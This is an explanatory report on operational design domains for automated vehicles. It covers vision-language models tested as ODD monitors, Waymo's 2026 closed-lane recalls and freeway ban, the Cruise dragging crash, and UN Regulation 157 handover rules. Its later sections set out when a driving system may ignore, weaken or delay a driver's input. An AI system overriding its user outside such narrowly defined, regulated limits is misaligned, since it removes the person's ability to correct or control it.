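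The San Francisco floods of 18 November 2026 show the limits of maps and forecasts. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several Waymo robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). A forecast can justify removing cars from a whole region, but it cannot identify which junctions will flood.

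Some conditions require both kinds of information. A map can mark an underpass that often floods, but the vehicle still has to detect the water and judge its depth. Capri's limit of "small depths only" would be hard to enforce automatically, because it gives no figure and a camera captures mainly the water's surface. A data feed can report a road closure, but until someone updates the feed, the vehicle has to recognise the cones and signs.

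### A 2026 test of AI models as ODD monitors

Training a separate detector for every condition in an ODD takes a lot of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that interpret images and text, could recognise the conditions without special training. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Volkswagen.

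The researchers collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions, covering signs, road markings, scenery, weather and hazards such as illegible signs. Each photograph had one correct label. They measured recall, the share of photographs that a model labelled correctly.

They first tried nine ways of instructing one model, GPT-4o. With a plain list of all the conditions, its recall was 0.40. Splitting the task among five specialist roles, such as a weather expert and a signs expert, raised recall to 0.59. Also telling the model to reason through the visible evidence raised it to 0.73, but the instructions then took almost 25,000 tokens (units of text) per image. Asking the model to identify the type of road first, and then consider only the conditions that fit that type, reduced recall to 0.22. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first answer carrying over into the second.

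They compared four models using the best instructions. They ran a second test on Mapillary Vistas, an existing collection of street scenes with fewer and more common categories. In this test they also measured precision, the share of a model's detections that were correct.

| Model | Recall, 232 conditions | Recall, weather only | Recall, street scenes | Precision, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
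| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to be the only on-board ODD monitor. They consider the models more useful for checking a route in advance, when a person can catch mistakes. They also warn against judging models by recall alone. On the street scenes, Gemini missed the least, but 29 percent of its detections were wrong. In a moving vehicle, a false detection could trigger an unnecessary stop, which is hazardous in dense traffic.

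The figures do not directly estimate how often a vehicle would miss an ODD exit. Conditions on the road would often be harder to recognise, because the researchers chose clear photographs, mostly taken in daylight. But picking one label out of 232 is harder than deciding whether a condition is permitted, and a vehicle sees many images of the same scene. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. The weather scores are less certain than the overall scores because they are based on only 120 photographs.

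### A worked example: visibility and speed for a shuttle

One ODD limit follows directly from physics. A vehicle should be able to stop within the distance at which it can reliably detect an obstacle. If it travels at speed v, takes time t to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/2a

A shuttle moving at 25 km/h (6.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and gentle braking at 2 m/s², travels 3.5 m before it starts to brake and 12.1 m while braking, or about 15.5 m in all. A car at 105 km/h, with the same delay and braking twice as hard, needs about 121 m to stop. The car is 4.2 times as fast but needs nearly eight times the distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

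Rearranging the formula gives the highest speed from which a vehicle can stop within a distance d:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

Suppose the shuttle must also leave a 3 m gap in front of an obstacle, as the Las Vegas shuttle did. At 25 km/h it then has to detect obstacles at least 18.5 m away. In thicker fog, the permitted speed falls:

| Reliable detection distance | Distance available for stopping | Highest speed |
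|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 17 m | 25 km/h (the shuttle's maximum) |
| 15 m | 12 m | 21.6 km/h |
| 10 m | 7 m | 15.8 km/h |
| 5 m | 2 m | 7.2 km/h |

If fog reduced the car's detection distance to 50 m, its permitted speed would fall from 105 km/h to about 65 km/h, even without a gap. The same fog would not slow the shuttle. A sensible fog limit therefore depends on the vehicle, and one copied from another vehicle's ODD could be dangerous or needlessly strict.

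The formula also shows that an ODD with only separate speed limits for fog and ice would allow the shuttle to go too fast when both occur together. Suppose ice halves the shuttle's braking to 1 m/s². In clear air, with a detection distance of 40 m, the shuttle could still travel at 25 km/h. Fog without ice, with a detection distance of 15 m, would limit it to 21.6 km/h. With both, the limit is 15.9 km/h.

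These speeds assume a stationary obstacle. From 21.6 km/h, the shuttle takes 3.5 seconds to stop, and an oncoming cyclist at 15 km/h would cover nearly 15 m in that time. An ODD for a path with cyclists therefore needs a lower speed or a longer detection distance, unless the maker can safely assume that the cyclist will brake or steer away.

The maker has to measure how far its own sensors detect the objects that matter, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing, and can't rely on the visibility figure in a weather report either. One standard measure of visibility, the meteorological optical range, is the distance over which the air cuts a beam of light to 5 percent of its original strength. Light from a laser sensor has to travel to the object and back. If fog affects the laser as much as it affects visible light, the beam falls to 5 percent when the object is only half that distance away, even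 before counting the light the object doesn't reflect.

Some weather limits are set for reasons other than stopping distance. Khastgir defines moderate snow as snow that reduces human visibility to between 500 m and 1 km. Capri excluded anything heavier, although a slow vehicle can stop in a small fraction of 500 m. A limit like this is more likely to be based on other effects of snow, such as poorer grip and sensor interference.

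### Can an ODD cover everything?

A common objection is that no list can include every condition a vehicle will meet. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that public traffic is an open world in which almost anything can happen, so the boundaries of an ODD are uncertain. ISO concedes that, in practice, no definition will cover every attribute of the place where a vehicle runs, or everything that happens there.

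Combinations of conditions make the problem worse. Khastgir lists five classes of rain, thirteen of wind and three of snow, along with day, night and low light. Counting "no rain" and "no snow" as additional options, that makes 936 combinations, or 6,552 across the seven types of driving area. Some of these never occur, but the count excludes traffic, junctions and the state of the road surface.

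Part of the objection confuses conditions with events. ISO separates the ODD from a scenario, which adds what other road users do. A lorry reversing towards a shuttle is an event, so the ODD does not need to list it, but an ADS that drives in city streets has to deal with it whether or not anyone foresaw it. This distinction does not help with unlisted conditions, such as smoke, or with events that the ADS has never learned to handle.

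*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing an ODD with probabilities, because nobody can list every driving situation. In principle, testers can then sample combinations of conditions systematically and see which ones they have neglected. The method does not help with a condition that nobody thought to include in the model.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) starts from recorded data instead of an expert's list. This can expose gaps that separate ranges for each condition would hide. For example, a maker may have plenty of data from dry nights and rainy days but none from rainy nights. Separate ranges for light and rain would still include rainy nights, while a boundary drawn around the data could exclude them. But recorded data are incomplete, and rare dangers are the most likely to be missing.

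Another approach monitors the AI model as well as the surroundings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a model learns only an approximation of the ODD, so some situations lie inside the ODD but outside what the model has learned. For instance, an ODD might permit cyclists even though the training images contained almost no recumbent bicycles. A recumbent cyclist on a dry street at noon would be within the ODD's limits, but the ADS might fail to recognise the rider. A detector that compares new images with the training data might flag the image as unfamiliar.

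This seems a necessary addition to checking the listed conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, notes that engineers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the task. But the detector may also be a learned model with its own blind spots. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes neural detectors because each would need its own safety evidence and ODD.

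The most practical approach is to assume that some exits will happen and design a response to them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* calls ODD exits inevitable in an open environment and requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition when one occurs. This works only if the vehicle detects that something is wrong. A very cautious design would detect more exits by treating anything unfamiliar as one, but *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* observes that extreme caution would compromise mobility. The maker therefore has to decide how many unnecessary stops to accept for each additional real exit detected, which a list of attributes cannot determine.

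## What goes wrong at the edge of the domain, and is stopping always safe?

When a Level 4 vehicle reaches the limit of its ODD or develops a fault, its ADS can stop in the lane, pull over, or continue to a safer place. Stopping keeps the vehicle from running into anyone, but other traffic can still hit it, and it may block the road. Moving it out of the way means driving again, possibly with the fault that made it stop.

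### Choosing a minimal risk manoeuvre

| Manoeuvre | When it makes sense | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | The ADS can no longer steer or see reliably, or someone may be close to the vehicle | A crash from behind, or a blocked road |
| Pull over | The ADS can still steer and can see a clear space at the roadside | Hitting a cyclist, a pedestrian or another car on the way |
| Continue to a safer place | The fault is minor, or an exit or car park is close | A second failure, or more driving in conditions the ADS can't handle |

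A car that halts in a city lane is less likely to cause a serious crash than one that halts on a motorway, because the surrounding traffic is slower. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop from 40 km/h, but about 115 m from 105 km/h. In a city, the main problem may be obstruction, as when Waymo cars stalled during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

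The safer choice also depends on how long help takes to arrive. Suppose pulling on to a hard shoulder carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash and waiting there adds negligible risk, while a car stopped in the lane has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash each minute. With these invented figures, pulling over is safer if help would take more than two minutes. But the first figure applies only if the ADS accurately detects what is around the vehicle. If it doesn't, pulling over may be the most dangerous choice.

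### Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway (motorway) lanes closed for construction. The details of the spring incidents come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and the regulator published. The autumn figures come from news reports of a second filing.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What happened |
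|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps and into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April entries until it had made operational changes to improve how its cars responded to closures. It imposed new restrictions on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area entries. Elliot Slade, a passenger in the Bay Area, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge.

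Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 fifth-generation automated driving systems. In its first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, the company only outlined the remedy and promised an update once the remedy was deployed. In its amended filing of 2 July, Waymo reported that every affected vehicle had received new software between 16 and 29 June. Freeway trips had resumed on 25 June.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them priority over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside a zone. Waymo added procedures to identify planned closures in advance, and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

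These measures did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The same day, Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the second filing, quoted in Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered closed lanes.

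The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones", despite earlier corrective measures, in a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

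Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Potter, a company spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to reconcile with 24 entries in seven months, which came in clusters and continued after a fleet-wide fix.

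On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes and a separate one over police hand signals. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed lanes that autumn. At the end of November it still had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

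### A missed ODD exit or a driving error?

If Waymo's ODD excludes construction zones, the cars that entered them left their ODD without detecting it. If the ODD includes freeways with roadworks, the cars were where they were designed to operate and drove badly.

A map published by the California Public Utilities Commission shows Waymo's Northern California ODD, including an expansion that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025, but neither it nor other public documents show how the company classifies a lane that a crew closed an hour ago. Under the ISO rule that a zone includes everything not explicitly excluded, roadworks on an approved freeway would be inside the ODD by default, but Waymo may not follow that rule.

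The evidence points more towards driving errors, at least in May. Waymo told NHTSA that its system had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. The first is a driving error, because choosing between hazards is part of the driving task. The second fits either explanation, because a car that does not recognise a construction zone can neither drive around it nor detect that it has left its ODD. Roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, so a freeway ODD that excluded them would be of little use unless the car could reliably detect them in advance.

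The Phoenix entries are more ambiguous. Road authorities had planned those closures, so Waymo could in principle have removed the ramps from its routes before the cars set off. The failure lay partly in the advance information, but the cars also drove past signs that should have made them stop.

The classification affects what engineers should fix. A missed exit from the domain calls for better monitoring and a suitable minimal risk manoeuvre, while a driving error calls for better recognition of cones and signs and better choices between hazards. Waymo's June remedy included measures of both kinds.

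If a car in a closed lane performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, it might stop among construction workers and machinery, or in the path of a lorry delivering materials. A car that can handle construction zones might do better to creep forward to the next gap in the cones. Waymo's June software slowed the car and gave remote staff more scope to help, which suggests the company did not think an immediate stop was always right.

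To a regulator, a car leaving its approved ODD may mean that the operator violated its permit, while dangerous driving inside the ODD may mean that the permit was too broad. The DMV narrowed the permit, which is a sensible response to either problem.

### Taking freeways out of the domain

An operator can suspend freeway trips without changing the ODD, just as it can pause service for a storm. The November recall goes further because Waymo, which both makes and operates the system, has formally acknowledged a safety defect in how its cars handle freeway closures. Its interim remedy is to keep driverless cars off freeways, which in effect removes freeways from the driverless ODD until Waymo can show that they belong there.

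Keeping the cars off freeways immediately prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, without anyone having to find the cause first. Waymo controls every vehicle, so it can apply the restriction without persuading thousands of owners to visit a garage.

But passengers lose some of the most useful trips when driverless cars can't use freeways. When Waymo extended its freeway service, Police1 cited a 45-mile (72 km) ride on US 101 from near San Francisco City Hall to San Jose's airport. On ordinary streets, that trip would be much slower, with many more junctions and pedestrians. The restriction removes one hazard but increases exposure to others for passengers who still make the trip.

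Narrowing the ODD also leaves the defect in place, which makes it hard to decide when to widen the ODD again. Waymo lifted its restrictions twice in 2026, and each time more cars entered closed lanes. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens freeways to driverless cars. The DMV has given no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so it can gather evidence while someone is able to intervene.

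For Waymo to be 95 percent confident that a car would wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, its cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without an error. Those closures would have to be varied enough to represent the ones the cars will meet. Simulated closures can count toward the total, but only if they reproduce the features that confused the cars on real roads.

### Flooded roads

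Waymo had used the same kind of interim remedy for floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 systems because a car "may slow but not stop" in this situation and could lose control.

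The car detected the danger but did not respond appropriately, so better sensors alone would not have prevented this incident. Slowing down is often a reasonable reaction to uncertainty, but deep water is unsafe to drive through even at low speed.

That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads with an elevated risk of flooding. The filing describes this as a change to the system's "approved scope of operation". Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. Water on city streets was still a problem in November, when robotaxis got stuck in San Francisco's floods. A car that stops before deep water may still trap the traffic behind it.

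### Cruise in 2023: harm from pulling over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The fullest account is a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, released in January 2024 with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Many of the findings are nonetheless unfavourable to Cruise.

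The Cruise car braked, hit the woman at about 19 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the lane after such a collision, so the car set off again to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The car made its final stop because it detected an abnormal difference in wheel speeds, not because it had recognised a person. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs had been visible to a side camera throughout, but the ADS detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would have investigated before driving on.

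Pulling over after a minor collision is usually reasonable because it protects the people in the car and clears the road. Here the ADS did so after it had misclassified the situation. The initial stop was already the best available minimal risk condition, since the greatest danger was to someone under the car. A safer rule is to stay still after any collision until the ADS or a remote person has established that nobody is beneath or beside the vehicle, although this would block more lanes after minor collisions.

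Cruise moved towards that rule in November 2023, when it recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them stationary in similar cases. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's handling of the aftermath did the company as much damage as the crash. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

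### EasyMile in 2020: harm from an abrupt stop

A stop can also injure the people inside. On 20 February 2020, a shuttle made by the French company EasyMile braked suddenly in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from her seat. The shuttle was moving at about 7 mph (11 km/h) and did not hit anything. The service had been carrying the public for about two weeks.

The city said the shuttle had detected a slight deviation in its steering and made an emergency stop, as EasyMile had programmed it to do. Although this was a cautious response from the point of view of anyone outside, the sudden braking was a hazard to a passenger without a seat belt.

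Low speed is not enough to protect passengers from hard braking. Braking from 7 mph at 5 m/s², a rate chosen for illustration, takes about 0.6 seconds and 1 m. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 1.6 seconds and 2.5 m. The extra 1.5 m may matter more than a passenger's balance if a child steps out in front of the shuttle, but probably not if the steering has drifted slightly on a clear road. A shuttle with a single emergency response brakes the same way in both cases, whereas one that matches its braking to the danger can stop gently when there is time.

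NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states within days of the fall. Later in 2020 it allowed service to resume with extra passenger protections, including seat belts. Columbus used its shuttles to deliver food boxes instead of carrying passengers. Seat belts reduce the harm from a hard stop but do not make false alarms less frequent.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

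Despite these failures, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. Potter also cites the company's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but a difference this large over so many miles is strong evidence that its service, as the company ran it, caused far fewer injuries than ordinary driving would have.

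Waymo's safety record reflects the company's limits on when and where its cars drive, as well as its software. The company takes its cars off the road in some storms and, at times, keeps them off freeways. If the human benchmark includes crashes in conditions that the cars avoided, part of their advantage comes from avoiding those conditions. Avoiding them is still a real safety benefit, but the record does not show that the cars would do as well if Waymo relaxed its limits.

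An average can also hide a weakness at the edge of the ODD. Suppose a fleet had three times the human crash rate in 1 percent of its miles and 85 percent fewer crashes than humans in the rest. If human drivers crashed at the same rate in both sets of miles, the fleet would still have about 82 percent fewer crashes overall. Nothing suggests that Waymo's figures break down this way, but we can't rule it out from the total alone.

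Crash counts miss many of these failures. The autumn entries into closed lanes happened after the period that Waymo analysed, and they would not have changed the result because nobody crashed. The lack of collisions is only partly reassuring, because eleven entries without one are statistically compatible with a collision risk as high as 24 percent per entry. The true uncertainty is greater because several of the entries happened together. A robotaxi that blocks a flooded street may not appear in the injury figures either.

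Very rare failures are hard to measure even with this much driving. If a failure like Cruise's occurred once every 100 million miles on average, a fleet would have about a 7 percent chance of covering 270 million miles without one.

The comparison is therefore good evidence about the service's overall safety but weak evidence about whether a particular limit is in the right place. When deciding whether driverless cars should return to freeways, the DMV would learn more from how many closures the cars encountered, what share they entered, and what they did next.

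## When a vehicle has controls, how does it hand over, and when does it ignore a person's input?

When its ADS reaches a limit, a vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals can hand control to a person aboard instead of stopping. But if the ADS disengages before that person is ready, nobody is driving. And if it disengages at the slightest touch of the wheel, a sleeping driver could end automated driving at motorway speed by bumping the wheel with a knee. Designers therefore make the vehicle respond to some inputs at once, delay its response to others, and ignore a few.

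*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for handover and driver input in automated lane keeping systems. These are Level 3 systems for roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

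Later supplements have not changed the override rules. The supplements up to June 2025 listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) cover topics such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. A draft due to go to a vote in March 2027 concerns how national approval authorities consult each other, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

### The handover, step by step

Under the regulation, a handover that the system starts goes as follows:

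1. The system issues a transition demand. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, it must do so early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver does not respond. For roadworks, bad weather or a fault, it must do so on detection.
2. The driver sees a warning and also hears or feels one. Any film or game on the car's own screens switches off. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include vibration or another physical cue, unless the car is stationary.
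3. The system checks that the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention. Looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors counts, and so does a head position directed mainly at driving.
4. The system switches off, and the driver takes over the steering, braking and acceleration together. A visual warning confirms the change.
5. If nobody takes over, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began.

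The system has to keep driving until the driver takes over. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. The table shows how far a car travels at a constant speed if nobody responds. The 95 km/h row matches the top speed of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in Germany.

| Speed | First 4 seconds | Full 10 seconds | Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² | Total from demand to standstill |
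|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 106 m | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system should normally aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². If it braked more gently, at 2 m/s², a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to issue the demand 687 m before the end of the motorway.

A hazard can be less than ten seconds away, even though ten seconds is the minimum wait before the manoeuvre. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane 200 m ahead would reach it in 5.5 seconds. Stopping at 5 m/s², the hardest braking that does not count as an emergency manoeuvre, takes 130 m, so the car has less than two seconds before it must start to brake. The system has to make that stop itself, whether or not the driver has looked up. Takeover experiments can show how many drivers respond within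 ten seconds, but the design also has to work for those who don't.

After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows for the car being unable to meet every requirement at that point, but the car must still aim for a safe handover.

### Checking the driver before there is a problem

The system must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, because a demand is of little use if the driver's seat is empty.

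The system must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. It must have detected at least two of these signs in the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds of the warning starting.

Suppose a driver falls unconscious just after the system has confirmed both signs, but stays upright and belted. If the maker uses the full allowances, 30 seconds pass before the warning, 15 more before the demand, and at least 10 more before the minimal risk manoeuvre. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels almost 2 km. The system is driving throughout, but the driver can't take over if it fails. A maker can shorten this distance by checking more often, but that would produce more false warnings for drivers who are merely sitting still.

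Once the manoeuvre has stopped the car, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system without restarting the car.

### What the wheel and pedals do

A driver can also take over without a demand from the system. The system's response depends on which control the driver uses and whether they are holding the wheel.

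| Driver's action | Immediate effect | Does automated driving end? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel firmly while holding it | The car follows the driver's steering | Yes, unless the system suppresses the input |
| Brakes harder than the system, holding the wheel | The car slows as the driver asks | Yes |
| Brakes harder than the system, hands off the wheel | The car slows, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand | Not yet |
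| Presses the accelerator, hands off the wheel | The car may speed up within the system's safety limits, and a transition demand begins | Not yet |
| Switches on an indicator | A transition demand begins | Not yet |
| Uses the off switch while holding the wheel | The system switches off | Yes |

Ordinary cruise control switches off when the driver touches the brake, which is safe because the driver is already steering. In a Level 3 car, a driver reading a book might press the brake in alarm. If that switched the whole system off, the car would slow down with nobody steering it. The system therefore keeps steering while it prompts the driver to take the wheel. If the driver does not, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre that brings the car to a controlled stop.

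Each control needs a threshold, so that a bump does not count as a command. For steering, the threshold must combine force and duration, and vary with factors including the driver's attentiveness. A sensible design would require little force from a driver who is watching the road and more from one who is looking down at a phone. The off switch needs similar protection, such as a long press, a double press or two buttons at once.

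The United Nations gives no figure for these thresholds. The maker chooses them and justifies them to the technical service, which tests the car for approval. Engineers can therefore fit the threshold to the car, but the same tug on the wheel could end automated driving in one model and not in another, and someone who drives a hire car for a week is unlikely to know how the models differ.

Any threshold delays deliberate inputs a little. If a steering input had to last half a second, for example, a car at 130 km/h would travel 18 m before responding to the driver. Lowering the threshold reduces that distance but makes accidental takeovers more likely.

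During a transition demand, holding the wheel is enough to take over only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. This check could fail if the camera cannot see the driver's eyes, for example behind dark sunglasses. The driver can still take over by steering firmly, or by braking while holding the wheel, so a failed eye check alone should not prevent a takeover.

After the handover, the car must not drop automatically into a Level 2 mode that steers or controls speed continuously. This rule prevents dangerous mode confusion, in which the driver feels the wheel moving by itself and assumes the car is still responsible for watching the road. The car may fade out its steering support, and automatic emergency braking stays on.

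### When a car may overrule its driver

The regulation's detailed rules allow the system to weaken or suppress an input to any control if it detects that the input itself is creating an imminent risk of collision. This qualifies the statement in the regulation's introduction that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system".

The test is whether braking at less than 5 m/s² could avoid the collision. If a car is closing on an obstacle at speed v across a gap d, it needs to brake at v²/2d. Suppose a driver steers into a lane behind a vehicle that is 72 km/h (20 m/s) slower. With a gap of 60 m, the car would need to brake at 3.3 m/s², so under this test the system may not suppress the steering. With a gap of 30 m, it would need 6.7 m/s², and the system may hold the car in its lane.

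Ignoring a driver's input is most useful when the driver is startled. Someone who wakes to an alarm behind stationary traffic might stamp on the accelerator instead of the brake, and if the car responded to the pedal, it would drive into the vehicles ahead.

The system judges the risk with the same sensors that may have caused the problem. For example, a driver may swerve to avoid a ladder that the car has failed to detect. If the system correctly detects a motorcycle in the next lane, blocking the swerve may save the rider, but if the detection is false, the car has blocked the driver's best escape. The regulation permits suppression but does not require it, so the maker has to decide how certain a detection must be before the system can override the driver. Reducing the input instead of cancelling it is a compromise, but the car may then hit both the ladder and the motorcycle.

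The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the imminent risk has passed. If it is braking hard to avoid a pedestrian, grabbing the wheel does not necessarily cancel the braking. In a severe failure, makers may use other override strategies, which they must declare and the technical service must assess.

### Why a Level 4 system can take its time

SAE International allows longer delays at Levels 4 and 5. In its list of roles, a Level 3 system disengages immediately when the user asks, while a Level 4 system may wait to smooth the transition or avoid a hazard. On a strict reading, the delay that UN Regulation No. 157 allows in an emergency does not fit the Level 3 description. The regulation does not have to match that description, because SAE International's standard is voluntary.

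A Level 3 system relies on a person as its fallback, so it could disable that fallback by not releasing the controls. A Level 4 system can delay the handover because its safety does not depend on the person taking over.

In SAE International's example of a close-packed convoy, the ADS might delay handing over because a driver could not react in time. If the convoy travels at 90 km/h (25 m/s) with 10 m gaps, each vehicle covers the gap in 0.4 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 37.5 m before touching the brake. If the vehicle in front braked hard just after the handover, no ordinary driver could avoid hitting it. The ADS therefore steers the vehicle out of the convoy before handing over.

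SAE International sets no maximum for how long a vehicle may delay handing over control. Driving through a 200 m bend at 80 km/h takes 9 seconds, which a user might accept, but leaving a convoy in heavy traffic could take much longer. A user who does not know why the wheel is unresponsive may think it is broken and pull harder, so the vehicle should at least show it has registered the request.

A vehicle that does not hand over the steering can still let a passenger stop it. In SAE International's scheme, a Level 4 system goes to a minimal risk condition when a user requests one. A passenger who thinks the ADS is making a mistake can therefore end the trip, provided the vehicle gives them a way to make that request and the ADS works well enough to carry it out.

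### How makers build a lock

The simplest lock is software that ignores a control. It works for any control that sends an electrical signal instead of moving a mechanical part, as modern gear selectors, parking brakes and start buttons often do. The control stays in place and feels normal, but using it has no effect. The part is cheap and has no extra mechanism that could jam, but a person cannot tell by looking whether the control is active.

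Steering input is harder to ignore because most cars have a metal column between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The ADS turns the column with a motor, and a person can feel the movement and push against it. The motor can resist, but it cannot keep the person's force from reaching the column. A decoupled steering wheel has no mechanical connection to the road wheels while the ADS drives. Sensors read its position, motors turn the road wheels, and a computer controls whether moving the steering wheel affects them.

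Decoupling the steering wheel from the road wheels creates a problem when the driver takes over. If the car is in a bend with its road wheels turned by 4 degrees and the steering ratio is 15 to 1, the steering wheel should be at 60 degrees. If it is still centred when the computer reconnects it, the car will start to straighten up in the middle of the bend. The system can first turn the steering wheel to match, or phase in the driver's steering gradually, but either takes time, which is another practical reason to delay a handover until the road is straight.

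A retracting wheel goes further by moving the control out of reach. BYD fits a folding wheel to an ordinary driver-operated production car, the Fang Cheng Bao Tai 9, which went on sale in China in November 2026. Potter reports in *BYD Puts A Folding Steering Wheel Into Production* that the wheel rotates flat and drops into the dashboard in about 10 seconds, and only while the car is parked. If a wheel took as long to come back out, it would use up the ten-second wait in a Level 3 handover before the driver could hold it. Such a wheel suits parking, or a Level 4 system that does not need the driver.

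BYD's brand rates the mechanism for 80,000 cycles, or about 22 years at ten a day. That rating covers wear, but not whether the wheel would come out after a crash bent the dashboard or the car lost power.

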